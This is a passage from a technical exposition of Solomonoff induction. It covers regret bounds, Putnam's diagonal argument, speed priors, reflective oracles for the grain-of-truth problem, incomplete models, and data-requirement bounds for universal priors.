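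A rival whose program contains 1,000 bits of next year's football results can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits, but this loss is acceptable because nobody could have written that program. Another rival's program might contain a billion random bits unrelated to the data. The older bound depends on program length, so it would allow this rival to win by a billion bits, while the new bound allows almost nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program, even one that uses coin tosses, can create information about the data. People therefore can't use what they already know to construct a rival that does much better.

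This is the most convincing reply so far to the complaint that the machine is arbitrary, because it ties most of the choice to the user's circumstances. Some of the choice remains in the constant, which is at least a billion on the machine that wastes its first billion bits. Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can choose the machine so that all the constants are small, but that still requires choosing a machine, though the choice is much less demanding. They also say that M^q may predict badly, and promise only that no realistic alternative would have done much better.

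The theorem doesn't help with the dogmatic prior. As long as the agent obeys its rule, that prior's total prediction loss over the whole history is at most one bit higher than the ordinary mixture's, so it passes any test of prediction loss. And M^q is no more computable than M, so a designer who is satisfied with the machine still has to approximate the mixture.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam showed that every computable approximation misses some computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's work on a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, Putnam required such a logic to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

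For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence on which it never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. At each step, we compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, then set the next bit to 0 if that probability is above one half and to 1 otherwise.

The "rule of succession" is a simple example. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives another 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This was the first of the two priors in the urn example. The construction goes as follows:

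| Bits so far | Predicted probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The result is the alternating sequence, which had a four-bit program on the toy machine. The rule of succession loses at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that expects alternation loses nothing, so the rule's regret relative to that predictor grows without limit.

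If we added "alternate" to the hypothesis class, the learner would soon learn to predict this sequence. But the improved learner is also computable, so the same construction gives a new sequence that it fails on. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if we keep adding such hypotheses, computing time rises drastically and some sequence still produces infinite regret.

The program that generates the sequence defeating a learner needs only the learner's own code and a few instructions to output the opposite of each prediction, and it runs in about the same time as the learner. So every computable learner, including every neural network, fails on some computable sequence whose description is hardly longer than the learner's.

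How much this matters depends on where the data come from. We have no reason to expect natural data to be the one sequence that defeats a particular learner, but an opponent with a copy of the learner could easily produce that sequence.

The argument also shows that the universal mixture is incomputable. If M were computable, we could compute the sequence that defeats it, and M's probability for the first t bits would be at most 2⁻ᵗ. But dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive number for any computable sequence, which is a contradiction. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) credits Solomonoff with a 2003 proof that any distribution satisfying his error bound must be incomputable.

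### Why the predictions are only limit-computable

Estimates of M(x) never fall as the search finds more programs that fit. But a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and its estimate can go up or down because both the numerator and the denominator rise.

In the toy example, the correct probability of another 1 after 1111 was 64.5/66, or about 0.977. Suppose the search finds "four ones, then zeros" first. The estimate is 0/1, or zero. When the search finds "all ones", the estimate jumps to 64/65, or about 0.985, and when it finds "fair coin", the estimate drops to 0.977. We know the search is then over on the toy machine, but on a universal machine we would never know whether another program could still change the estimate.

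The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare this to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Sterkenburg adds that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, which can't happen when the estimates only rise.

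No algorithm can approach the predictions steadily from below. Leike and Hutter proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If such an algorithm existed, a program could use it to build a sequence. The program would write ones until the algorithm's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeded one half, which must happen eventually because the mixture converges on the all-ones sequence. It would then write a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture gives each of these zeros a probability below one half, so it never converges on the sequence. This contradicts the convergence theorem.

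Solomonoff's rescaling of M into a true measure leaves the predictions limit-computable. Another way to turn M into a measure is to discard every program that eventually stops printing, but Leike and Hutter show that for some reference machines the resulting predictions are not limit-computable.

Sterkenburg objects to counting limit-computable methods as methods, even though a computer can approach them, because anyone who has to act on a prediction must stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the calculation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule is not computable, nobody can program it. Putnam's argument also rules out a limit-computable predictor that is universal for the limit-computable methods.

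### Cutting off long and slow programs

The standard way to get a usable learner is to include only programs of at most N bits and run each for at most T steps per predicted bit. The sum is then finite, and it approaches the universal mixture as both limits grow without bound.

The dominance argument still holds for the remaining hypotheses, because each has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴺ. On any sequence, the learner's total loss is therefore at most N bits more than that of the best remaining hypothesis. If one of these hypotheses is a deterministic program that predicts the whole sequence correctly, the learner gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most N times.

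Following the recipe literally would take far too much computing time. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need some 40,000 years to test them all. Practical learners therefore search only part of the class, which leaves further gaps in coverage.

Even without that difficulty, the limits exclude hypotheses for different reasons. The limit on length rules out hypotheses that need a lot of specific information, such as the vocabulary of a language. Ebtekar and colleagues' second input helps with this, because a program can look the vocabulary up there. The limit on steps rules out hypotheses that are simple to state but slow to run, which may include the true physics of our universe. The basic laws might fit into a short program, but to predict from those laws alone what a camera will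 record next, the program might have to simulate an enormous number of particles from the distant past onwards. That could take more steps than any computer inside the universe can perform.

A learner with a limit on steps would have to use hypotheses that take less computation, such as rules about how thrown objects fall. These can predict very well, but if the true source is outside the class, the problems of a missing hypothesis return, as in the papaya and tank examples. The N-bit bound on extra loss still holds, but only as an agnostic guarantee, relative to the class. So a designer who uses a cut-off can claim realizability only for sources that some program within the limits can reproduce, not for every computable source.

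A speed prior reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time increases, whereas the cut-off gives no weight to programs that need more than T steps and full weight to the rest. A simple speed prior divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so a program a million times slower is penalised as if it were about 20 bits longer. No computable hypothesis falls to zero just for being slow. A later section considers whether limits or penalties of this kind also keep out adversarial hypotheses.

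Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike first established how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). They proposed a variant that can predict any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. For Schmidhuber's original, they proved this only for deterministic sequences and left random sources as an open question.

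Their variant is computable, but computing it can take doubly exponential time, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ exceeds 10³⁰⁰ by the time n reaches 10. Filan and colleagues show that neither prior is computable in polynomial time, and Putnam's construction explains why. If a speed prior were computable in polynomial time, the sequence that defeats it would be too, but the prior provably predicts every sequence computable in polynomial time. In general, a learner that can predict every sequence computable within some kind of time limit usually needs more time than that limit allows.

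### Neth's dilemma

Sterkenburg reports a 2023 objection by the philosopher Sven Neth that two common defenses of universal priors can't be used together. The first defense is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because if the source is computable, the predictions of any two universal mixtures converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. The second is that incomputability doesn't matter, because computable approximations exist. According to Neth, the first defense holds only for the incomputable mixtures, which the second replaces with approximations.

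The predictions of two computable approximations need not converge. Let predictor A be the rule of succession, and let predictor B give half its weight to that rule and half to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 1. If the data are 101010..., A's probability for a 1 stays close to one half. After ten bits, B has put 99.96 percent of its weight on the alternating hypothesis, and its predictions approach certainty. Before seeing any data, B gave a probability of one half to this sequence, on which the two predictors never agree.

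More sophisticated approximations have the same problem. Each assigns zero probability to the infinite sequence that defeats it, while another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. If the sequence occurs, the two need not converge. They can differ because they use different reference machines or because they approximate the same machine in different ways.

Every universal machine gives every computable hypothesis some weight, so in the ideal case the choice of machine affects only the size of the weights. With the cut-off of N bits, the choice can also affect whether realizability holds, because a hypothesis that takes N − 10 bits on one machine may take N + 10 on another and be excluded from that machine's class.

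An advocate of the universal prior could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. The approximations would then converge, at least on the sequences they don't rule out, but this requirement adds assumptions about the world that go beyond computability. The universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. Neth's objection matters little to a designer who only wants good forecasts and doesn't claim universality, since every statistician works with assumptions of this kind.

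### Whether trained networks approximate the ideal

Some researchers think that neural networks already approximate the universal mixture without explicitly searching through programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to produce such an approximation deliberately by training networks to predict the output of random programs run on universal machines. They concluded that such data are valuable for training and can produce networks that learn universal prediction strategies. Each program ran for only a limited time, so the networks learned from a truncated version of the mixture.

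Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't explain all of this success. By the no-free-lunch argument, a network that does well on new inputs must have had a suitable bias before training.

Chris Mingard and colleagues looked for such a bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in Nature Communications in 2025). According to Sterkenburg, they took a standard fully connected network that computes Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. They set the network's parameters at random, without training, and recorded how often each function resulted, which gives a prior over functions. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, so a network with no bias would almost never compute any particular simple one.

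The frequencies were far from equal. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that shortens data by finding repeated stretches. Under this formula, a function that is 10 bits simpler is about a thousand times more likely. The pattern didn't depend much on how the researchers chose the random parameters, and other complexity measures gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why deep networks generalise, if real data are simple in the same sense. They describe the similarity to Solomonoff's method as only qualitative.

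The result shows a bias towards simplicity, but a narrower one than a universal prior has. Lempel–Ziv compression can't compress the digits of π much, because it can't distinguish them from random digits, while a universal mixture learns them because a short program generates them. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that random parameters of a wide network disproportionately often give functions that a much narrower network could compute. Ebtekar and colleagues note that narrow networks are closely related to short programs but not the same, and that nobody yet knows whether the bias extends to all short programs.

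*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), by Young and Witbrock, treats the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as an approximation of the mixture. Others have argued that learning from examples within a prompt resembles Solomonoff's method. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Cowsik and colleagues (2026) extended the approach of Grau-Moya and colleagues by letting the generator of random programs evolve along with the network.

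Young argues that the earlier comparisons leave out training. Solomonoff's method predicts one sequence, but a language model first learns from a large collection of texts in no particular order. Joining the texts into one long sequence can introduce patterns that the collection doesn't have, such as alphabetical order. Young instead starts with weights on all universal machines and updates them on the collection, so that training favours some reference machines over others.

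A more literal approximation uses a language model to generate the hypotheses. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, had GPT-4 propose six rules for each puzzle in a set of small grid puzzles. They scored each rule by multiplying its accuracy on the examples by a simplicity score based on the length of its text. They acknowledge that the method isn't universal, because no scoring can help if the correct rule isn't among the six. Under their published formula, the longest of the six rules gets a simplicity score of zero, so it has no influence however well it fits the examples.

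Sterkenburg doubts that calling any of these systems an approximation tells us much. For any computable predictor, even the rule of succession, we can design a universal machine on which that predictor has a one-bit program and all others have programs longer than N bits. With a cut-off at N bits, only the chosen predictor remains, and it counts as an approximation of that machine's mixture. If every computable method approximates the ideal on some machine, it is no special achievement for neural networks to do so. He also argues that the advice to get closer to the ideal is weak, because it gives no guidance on which machine to use or which of two approximations will do better in the near future.

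Ebtekar and colleagues would answer that the vantage point narrows the choice of machine, and that M^q is a useful baseline for measuring real systems. Their regret bound suggests measuring how many bits a system loses to the accessible rivals that use much less computing power. Sterkenburg's objection is much weaker if someone specifies the machine and the limits before looking at the system. Grau-Moya and colleagues came close to doing this, because they chose the machines that generated their training data. A model trained on ordinary text has no such machine, so saying that it approximates Solomonoff's prior doesn't specify which hypotheses its class contains.

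## What a universal class still leaves out

Even if a designer could run the universal mixture with no cut-offs and on a sensible reference machine, its class would still have gaps, because a universal prior covers only what programs can compute.

### Sources that no program can compute

A universal class leaves out incomputable sources, whose probabilities no program can calculate. If the true source is one of these, the convergence theorem doesn't apply. A source can be random and still be computable, like a fair coin. But on the papaya island, the share of tasty papayas might be a real number whose digits no program can print. Nearly all real numbers are like this, because there are far more real numbers than programs.

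Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The claim that all sources are computable depends on a thesis about physics that is hard to evaluate. The usual reply is that the mixture still competes with every computable predictor, whatever produced the data. Sterkenburg compares this reply to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction always works, and tried to show that it works whenever any method does.

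The mixture comes close to that because its extra loss is at most a constant. In the papaya example, the rule of succession is computable, and after a million papayas its total loss is only about ten bits higher than that of a forecaster who knew the exact share. The mixture's loss is at most a constant above the rule's, so the incomputable share adds little to its loss.

But the bound is relative to the computable predictors, so if they all do badly, the mixture may too. Sterkenburg adds that the mixture may fail to converge to the correct bits even on a sequence where some computable predictor does.

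### Worlds that react to the predictions

Suppose a city publishes the mixture's forecast of whether the ring road will jam tomorrow. If the forecast probability of a jam is above one half, drivers stay at home and the road is clear. Otherwise they all set out and the road jams. In both cases, the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of one half or less.

The drivers are carrying out Putnam's construction against the mixture. The mixture's probability for the traffic record at least halves every day, which dominance would rule out if their world were in the class. Levin's wider class contains the mixture itself, as a semimeasure, but this doesn't help because the drivers react to the mixture's forecasts, which are only limit-computable.

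The reply about computable rivals still holds here, but it is nearly worthless. The mixture loses at least one bit a day, and by dominance its total loss can exceed a computable rival's by no more than a fixed amount. In the long run, then, no computable method can predict the traffic any better than it could predict coin tosses. Yet someone who knew the drivers' habit and read the published forecast would be right every day.

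*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, argues that realizability fails for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard Bayesian theory places the agent outside its environment. An agent inside the world is too small to contain it, which is the problem Jessica Taylor described, and a complete model of the world would also have to include the agent and its model.

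Computable learners have this size problem too. A learner with cut-offs is a program, so a world that contains it may well be computable. But a learner that runs thousands of programs for up to T steps each needs far more than T steps per prediction, and so does any program that simulates the learner by running it. Unless some shortcut gives the same predictions within T steps, the limit excludes the worlds that contain the learner.

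### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists have studied the same difficulty since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analyzed players who repeatedly play the same game. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays the best strategy given those beliefs. If every prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players whose priors cover that class.

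*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a class contains the strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever, with one strategy for each t and one that never defects first. A player who considers only these strategies does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. That strategy is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the class.

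Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. More computing power doesn't close the gap. If everyone had a device that decides which programs halt, they could compute the old mixture's forecasts. But the device would also make new strategies possible, and they still couldn't compute the forecasts of a mixture over the larger class that includes them. Sterkenburg explains that the same arguments apply at every higher level of computing power.

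### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of device, the reflective oracle. Given a program T that may use coin tosses, an input x and a fraction p, the oracle answers whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle while it runs, so the oracle must answer questions about programs whose output depends on the oracle's answers.

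If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, it must answer no. In all other cases, including when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, it may answer at random with any odds.

Let T be a program for the drivers, where an output of 1 means a jam. T queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, the probability of a jam is 1 − q.

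- If q is above one half, a jam has a probability below one half. The rules then require the oracle always to answer no, so q should be zero.
- If q is below one half, a jam has a probability above one half. The rules then require it always to answer yes, so q should be one.
- If q is exactly one half, so is the probability of a jam. The rules allow a random answer in this case, and there is no contradiction.

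The road therefore jams on half the days, and a forecast of 50 percent is correct. The drivers could defeat the mixture because they always knew whether its forecast was above or below 50 percent. The oracle answers at random, with equal odds, at the one point where that knowledge would cause a contradiction.

The same freedom also handles programs that never finish. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, so its answers switch somewhere in between. Leike and colleagues find the switch by binary search and use its average position as the completed probability of a 1. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, and in this way every semimeasure becomes a proper measure.

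### What the oracle achieves and what it costs

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with a given reflective oracle can compute. They prove that the class contains a universal mixture over its own members, and that this mixture dominates all of them. An agent with the oracle can compute a best policy for the mixture. The class therefore includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, as well as all computable worlds.

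At least one reflective oracle has been proven to be limit-computable. The algorithm for computing it lists all possible questions and assigns provisional answers to the first k. It checks these answers by running the programs for k steps, and it backtracks if they break the rules. Each stage has only finitely many provisional answers to try, so the algorithm eventually settles on an answer to each question, but nobody can tell when it has. The oracle can't be used to decide which programs halt, because its random answers remove too much information.

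A grain of truth is not enough for good play if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. They give both players dogmatic priors, like the one that kept AIXI from pressing the button. The first player then repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round, the first by showing only heads or the second by repeating tails, tails, heads, but their priors keep them from trying. If all players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing within ε of the best response approaches one in any computable game.

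*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects part of this account. The paper, whose four authors include Leike and Taylor, concedes that the 2016 work did not entirely correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. The 2016 work concentrated on unknown games, which needed Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players are Bayesian and know the game. The new paper proves that such players, with beliefs over the reflective class, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because some of these equilibria require random play, which Bayesian reasoning does not require.

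The remedy is hard to put into practice. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". Sterkenburg objects to limit-computable methods because anyone who acts on them must stop the calculation at some point, and the same objection applies to a limit-computable oracle.

All the players must also consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different odds where the rules don't determine them, so an agent using one has no guarantee about opponents using another. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about one another. The theory assumes this agreement, which real players would have to reach by themselves.

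If the oracle is limit-computable, the enlarged class still leaves out worlds that contain a machine able to decide which programs halt. Such a machine could compute the new mixture's forecasts and always bring about the outcome with the lower forecast probability. This omission matters little if no such machine can exist, but then the claim of realizability again depends on a thesis about physics.

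### Agents that predict their own actions

In the work on reflective oracles described so far, an agent's hypotheses cover its surroundings, including the other players, but not the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues instead make each hypothesis a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy, so the agent predicts its next action as well as its next observation. Realizability then requires the class to contain the true joint description of the agent and its surroundings. They first assume this and work out how such agents behave. Then they use reflective oracles to construct a class that meets the condition and contains all computable universes, so their framework also has the oracle's drawbacks.

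The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. An agent that treats its own policy as separate from the world holds the other's choice fixed and defects. An agent in the new framework can treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, and cooperate. The universal prior makes this cooperation more likely because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If each player runs a 10,000-bit program, describing two unrelated programs takes about 20,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same program takes little more than 10,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to universes in which the players are alike.

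Decision theorists have long disputed whether agents should treat their own choices as evidence in this way. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should, but their convergence result doesn't settle the dispute. It guarantees that each agent's policy becomes approximately the best one according to the agent's own beliefs. Those include beliefs about actions the agent never takes, which its experience may never test.

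### Learning the labels when the inputs follow no rule

The gap most relevant to a learner of concepts arises outside games, when the inputs have no computable distribution. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers a learner that sees images of written characters, each followed by the character's code. A fairly simple rule links each image to its label, but we have no similar reason to expect that a program can compute the distribution of the images. If no program can, the source of the whole sequence is outside the class, even though the rule for the labels is computable.

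They reduce the problem to bits. In the sequence

00 11 11 00 11 00 00 ...

the second bit of each pair repeats the first, and the first can be anything. Any child would soon predict the second bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the universal mixture does so too, a question that had resisted experts for six years.

The regret bound does not guarantee that the mixture learns the copying rule. A computable predictor that uses the rule must still assign probabilities to the first bit of each pair, and if it always assigns one half, it loses one bit per pair. Suppose the mixture found some regularity in the first bits and lost only half a bit on each. It could then give the correct value of every second bit a probability of only 71 percent, losing another half bit each time, and still match the other predictor's total loss.

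Lattimore and colleagues prove that the ordinary mixture can fail by constructing a sequence on which it does. For a given number n, their procedure starts with the empty string and computes rising estimates of the mixture's probabilities for the string's two continuations. Whenever one of these estimates exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the procedure adds the opposite bit to the string. Each addition excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, so the string eventually stops growing, and both of its continuations then have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The string is much more probable than that, because a short program that stores only the number n can follow this procedure, print the string and then print nothing more. For n = 100, if 20 bits are enough to describe n, the mixture's probability that any bit follows the string is roughly 2⁻⁷⁹, up to a constant factor.

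Joining longer and longer strings of this kind and doubling every bit gives a sequence that always obeys the copying rule. Yet in infinitely many of the doubled pairs, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct second bit is below a fixed bound less than one.

The mixture loses the missing probability to programs that stop printing, not to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that one can therefore still predict with it by choosing the likelier bit. Solomonoff always defended a rescaling that fixes the failure by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum, so that the two probabilities add up to one. The rescaled mixture provably learns the copying rule. More generally, it learns any computable rule that predicts infinitely many bits correctly and abstains on the rest. On the bits the rule predicts, the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct value converges to one, whatever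 the other bits are.

A program that prints the data so far and then a wrong label specifies one exact finite string, because we can run the rule alongside the program and stop at the first label that disagrees with the rule. Programs that specify the string with the wrong label have about the same total weight as those that specify the string with the right one, because changing the last bit takes only a few extra instructions. But as the data grow, the total weight of programs that specify exactly the data so far becomes negligible compared with that of all programs that print those data and may continue. The wrong label's share of the probability therefore shrinks to zero. The claim that the weight becomes negligible rests on a theorem that Lattimore and colleagues cite as unpublished.

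This result is useful for teaching a machine a concept, since the inputs can be anything, even an opponent's choices. But Lattimore and colleagues prove no bound on how long the learning takes, although they suggest that one based on the length of the rule may exist. The labels must also follow the rule without random errors, and people rarely label thousands of images without making some.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

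*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a fellowship project supervised by Wyeth and Ebtekar, extends the result to random errors for the mixture over the reflective class. Kusum's hypotheses are incomplete models, which set a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1. If the labeller is right between 90 and 95 percent of the time, the bounds are 0.90 and 0.95 where the rule gives the label 1, and 0.05 and 0.10 where it gives 0. For the bits that encode the image, the bounds are 0 and 1, which allow any probability.

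To show that the mixture learns such a model, Kusum constructs a second predictor from the mixture. It uses the mixture's forecast when that forecast is within the bounds and otherwise moves it to the nearest bound. Both predictors make the same forecasts for the images, so the mixture can no longer offset losses on labels with gains elsewhere. Programs with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts, so the second predictor is in the class, and dominance limits how much worse the mixture can do than the second predictor. This proof does not apply to the ordinary mixture, because its forecasts are only limit-computable.

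It follows that if the true source respects the bounds, the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one. If d is the distance between a forecast and that range, the expected sum of d² over all time is at most

(K + C) × ln 2 / 2

where K is the description length of the bounds and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the coding conventions. If K + C is 1,000 bits, the forecasts are expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times. When the two bounds coincide, the model gives exact probabilities for the labels and the mixture learns them. For the ordinary rescaled mixture, that case is still open.

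Kusum also proves that the reflective mixture is calibrated on every sequence, with no assumption about the source. For example, if it keeps giving forecasts near 70 percent, about 70 percent of those events happen in the long run. Calibration is useful, but it is a weak requirement. If a road jams every other day, a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of a jam every day is calibrated despite missing the pattern.

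Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) introduced incomplete models, which represent a hypothesis as a set of probability measures and treat each one as possible. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed the idea into infra-Bayesianism, which also covers decisions. An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across the measures in a hypothesis. If the hypothesis puts the probability that a bridge will hold between 0.90 and 0.99, an agent that wants the bridge to hold plans as if the probability were 0.90.

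Realizability then requires only that some hypothesis be correct about whatever it specifies. One hypothesis could describe how many cars the ring road can carry and leave the drivers' reactions open, so the learner would not need to model a world that contains the learner itself. But planning for the worst case can mean giving up good results that a fuller model would have shown to be safe. A hypothesis that allows every measure also always meets this condition, but it predicts nothing. Designers therefore still need the class to contain a true hypothesis that is specific about the things they care about.

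## How much data a universal class needs

Suppose the class contains a true hypothesis specific enough to be useful. The convergence theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, but dominance gives a bound on the total error that depends on K, the description length of the true hypothesis.

### From dominance to a limit on total loss

Let h be a hypothesis with description length K, so that its weight is 2^(−K). By dominance, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) h(x) for every sequence x. A predictor's loss on one bit is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to that bit. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, the losses add up to log 1/M(x) for the mixture and log 1/h(x) for h. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality therefore gives

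log 1/M(x) ≤ log 1/h(x) + K

Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total regret relative to h is at most K bits for every finite sequence, however long, so the bound requires no assumption about the source. Some definitions of the mixture add a constant that depends on the reference machine. The figures below omit this constant.

If the data contain no noise and h predicts every bit correctly with certainty, then h loses nothing and the mixture loses at most K bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K times. If K is 1,000, about the length of 125 characters of text, it happens at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends. Smaller errors lose less, so they can happen more often. The mixture loses 0.0145 bits when it gives the true bit a probability of 99 percent, so it can give the true bit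 99 percent or less at most about 69,000 times.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) argue in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that for sequences of bits we can't expect a better limit than K, because each observation reveals at most one bit of information about the source. For example, if a sequence starts with 1,000 coin tosses, nobody can predict them.

The learner should average over hypotheses to limit the number of mistakes it can make. If the mixture gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, observing that bit removes at least half of the remaining weight. A learner that follows only the shortest program consistent with the data may eliminate just that one program with each mistake, so the number of mistakes can grow like 2^K. With K = 20, that is about a million mistakes instead of 20.

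The limit also assumes that the learner sees the true outcome after every prediction. Suppose the same picture, out of a million possible pictures, comes up every time. A learner that sees it once can predict it from then on. But if the learner finds out only whether its guess was right, it may have to try all the others first. The limit also doesn't cover the tank learner's confident answers, because no label follows them.

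### Noisy sources

If the source is random, even someone who knows the true probabilities keeps losing bits. What matters then is the gap between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true one. The square of this gap is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, measured with natural logarithms. By dominance, the expected divergences add up to at most K ln 2, where the factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits to natural logarithms. Therefore

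expected sum of squared gaps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits this result to Solomonoff's 1978 paper. For K = 1,000 the limit is about 347. A gap of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the sum, so the limit allows about 3.5 million gaps of that size, fifty times as many as the 69,000 in the noise-free case. Noise slows learning because it takes many tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time.

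The limit applies to an average over all sequences the source might produce, so an unlucky sequence could exceed it. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) cites a result showing that large excesses are very unlikely. The result uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For K = 1,000, the expected total of these distances is at most 693, and the chance that the total exceeds 703 is below 1 percent.

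A limit on the sum of squared gaps doesn't limit the sum of the gaps themselves. Gaps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, although their squares add up to less than one. Hutter therefore proved a separate limit on the expected number of wrong guesses, assuming that each predictor guesses at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose K = 1,000. If a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities makes no wrong guesses, the mixture's expected number is at most 693. If that predictor's expected number is a million, the mixture's is at most about 38,000 higher.

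### Comparison with a finite class

The sample-size formula for finite classes leads to a similar figure. Take the class of all self-delimiting programs of at most 1,000 bits. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, because their weights add up to at most one and none is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For an error of 1 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, the formula gives

m ≥ (1,000 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.01 ≈ (693 + 3) / 0.01

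or about 70,000 examples. If the class contains all programs of up to a million bits, the formula asks for about 69 million. At ten seconds per label, one person would need almost a century of full-time work to provide them.

The first figure is close to the 69,000 predictions on which the mixture could assign the true bit a probability of 99 percent or less. In both cases the learner needs about K bits of information to single out one hypothesis. If a rule has a 99 percent chance of being right on an example, that example provides only 0.0145 bits of evidence against the rule.

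The guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| What the guarantee limits | Assumptions | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra log loss compared with h | None about the source | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Predictions that give the true bit one half or less | h predicts every bit with certainty | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected sum of squared gaps | h is the true source and is computable | 347 | 347,000 |
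| Examples needed for 1 percent error with 95 percent confidence | Independent examples, labels without noise, true rule among the programs of up to K bits | 70,000 | 69 million |

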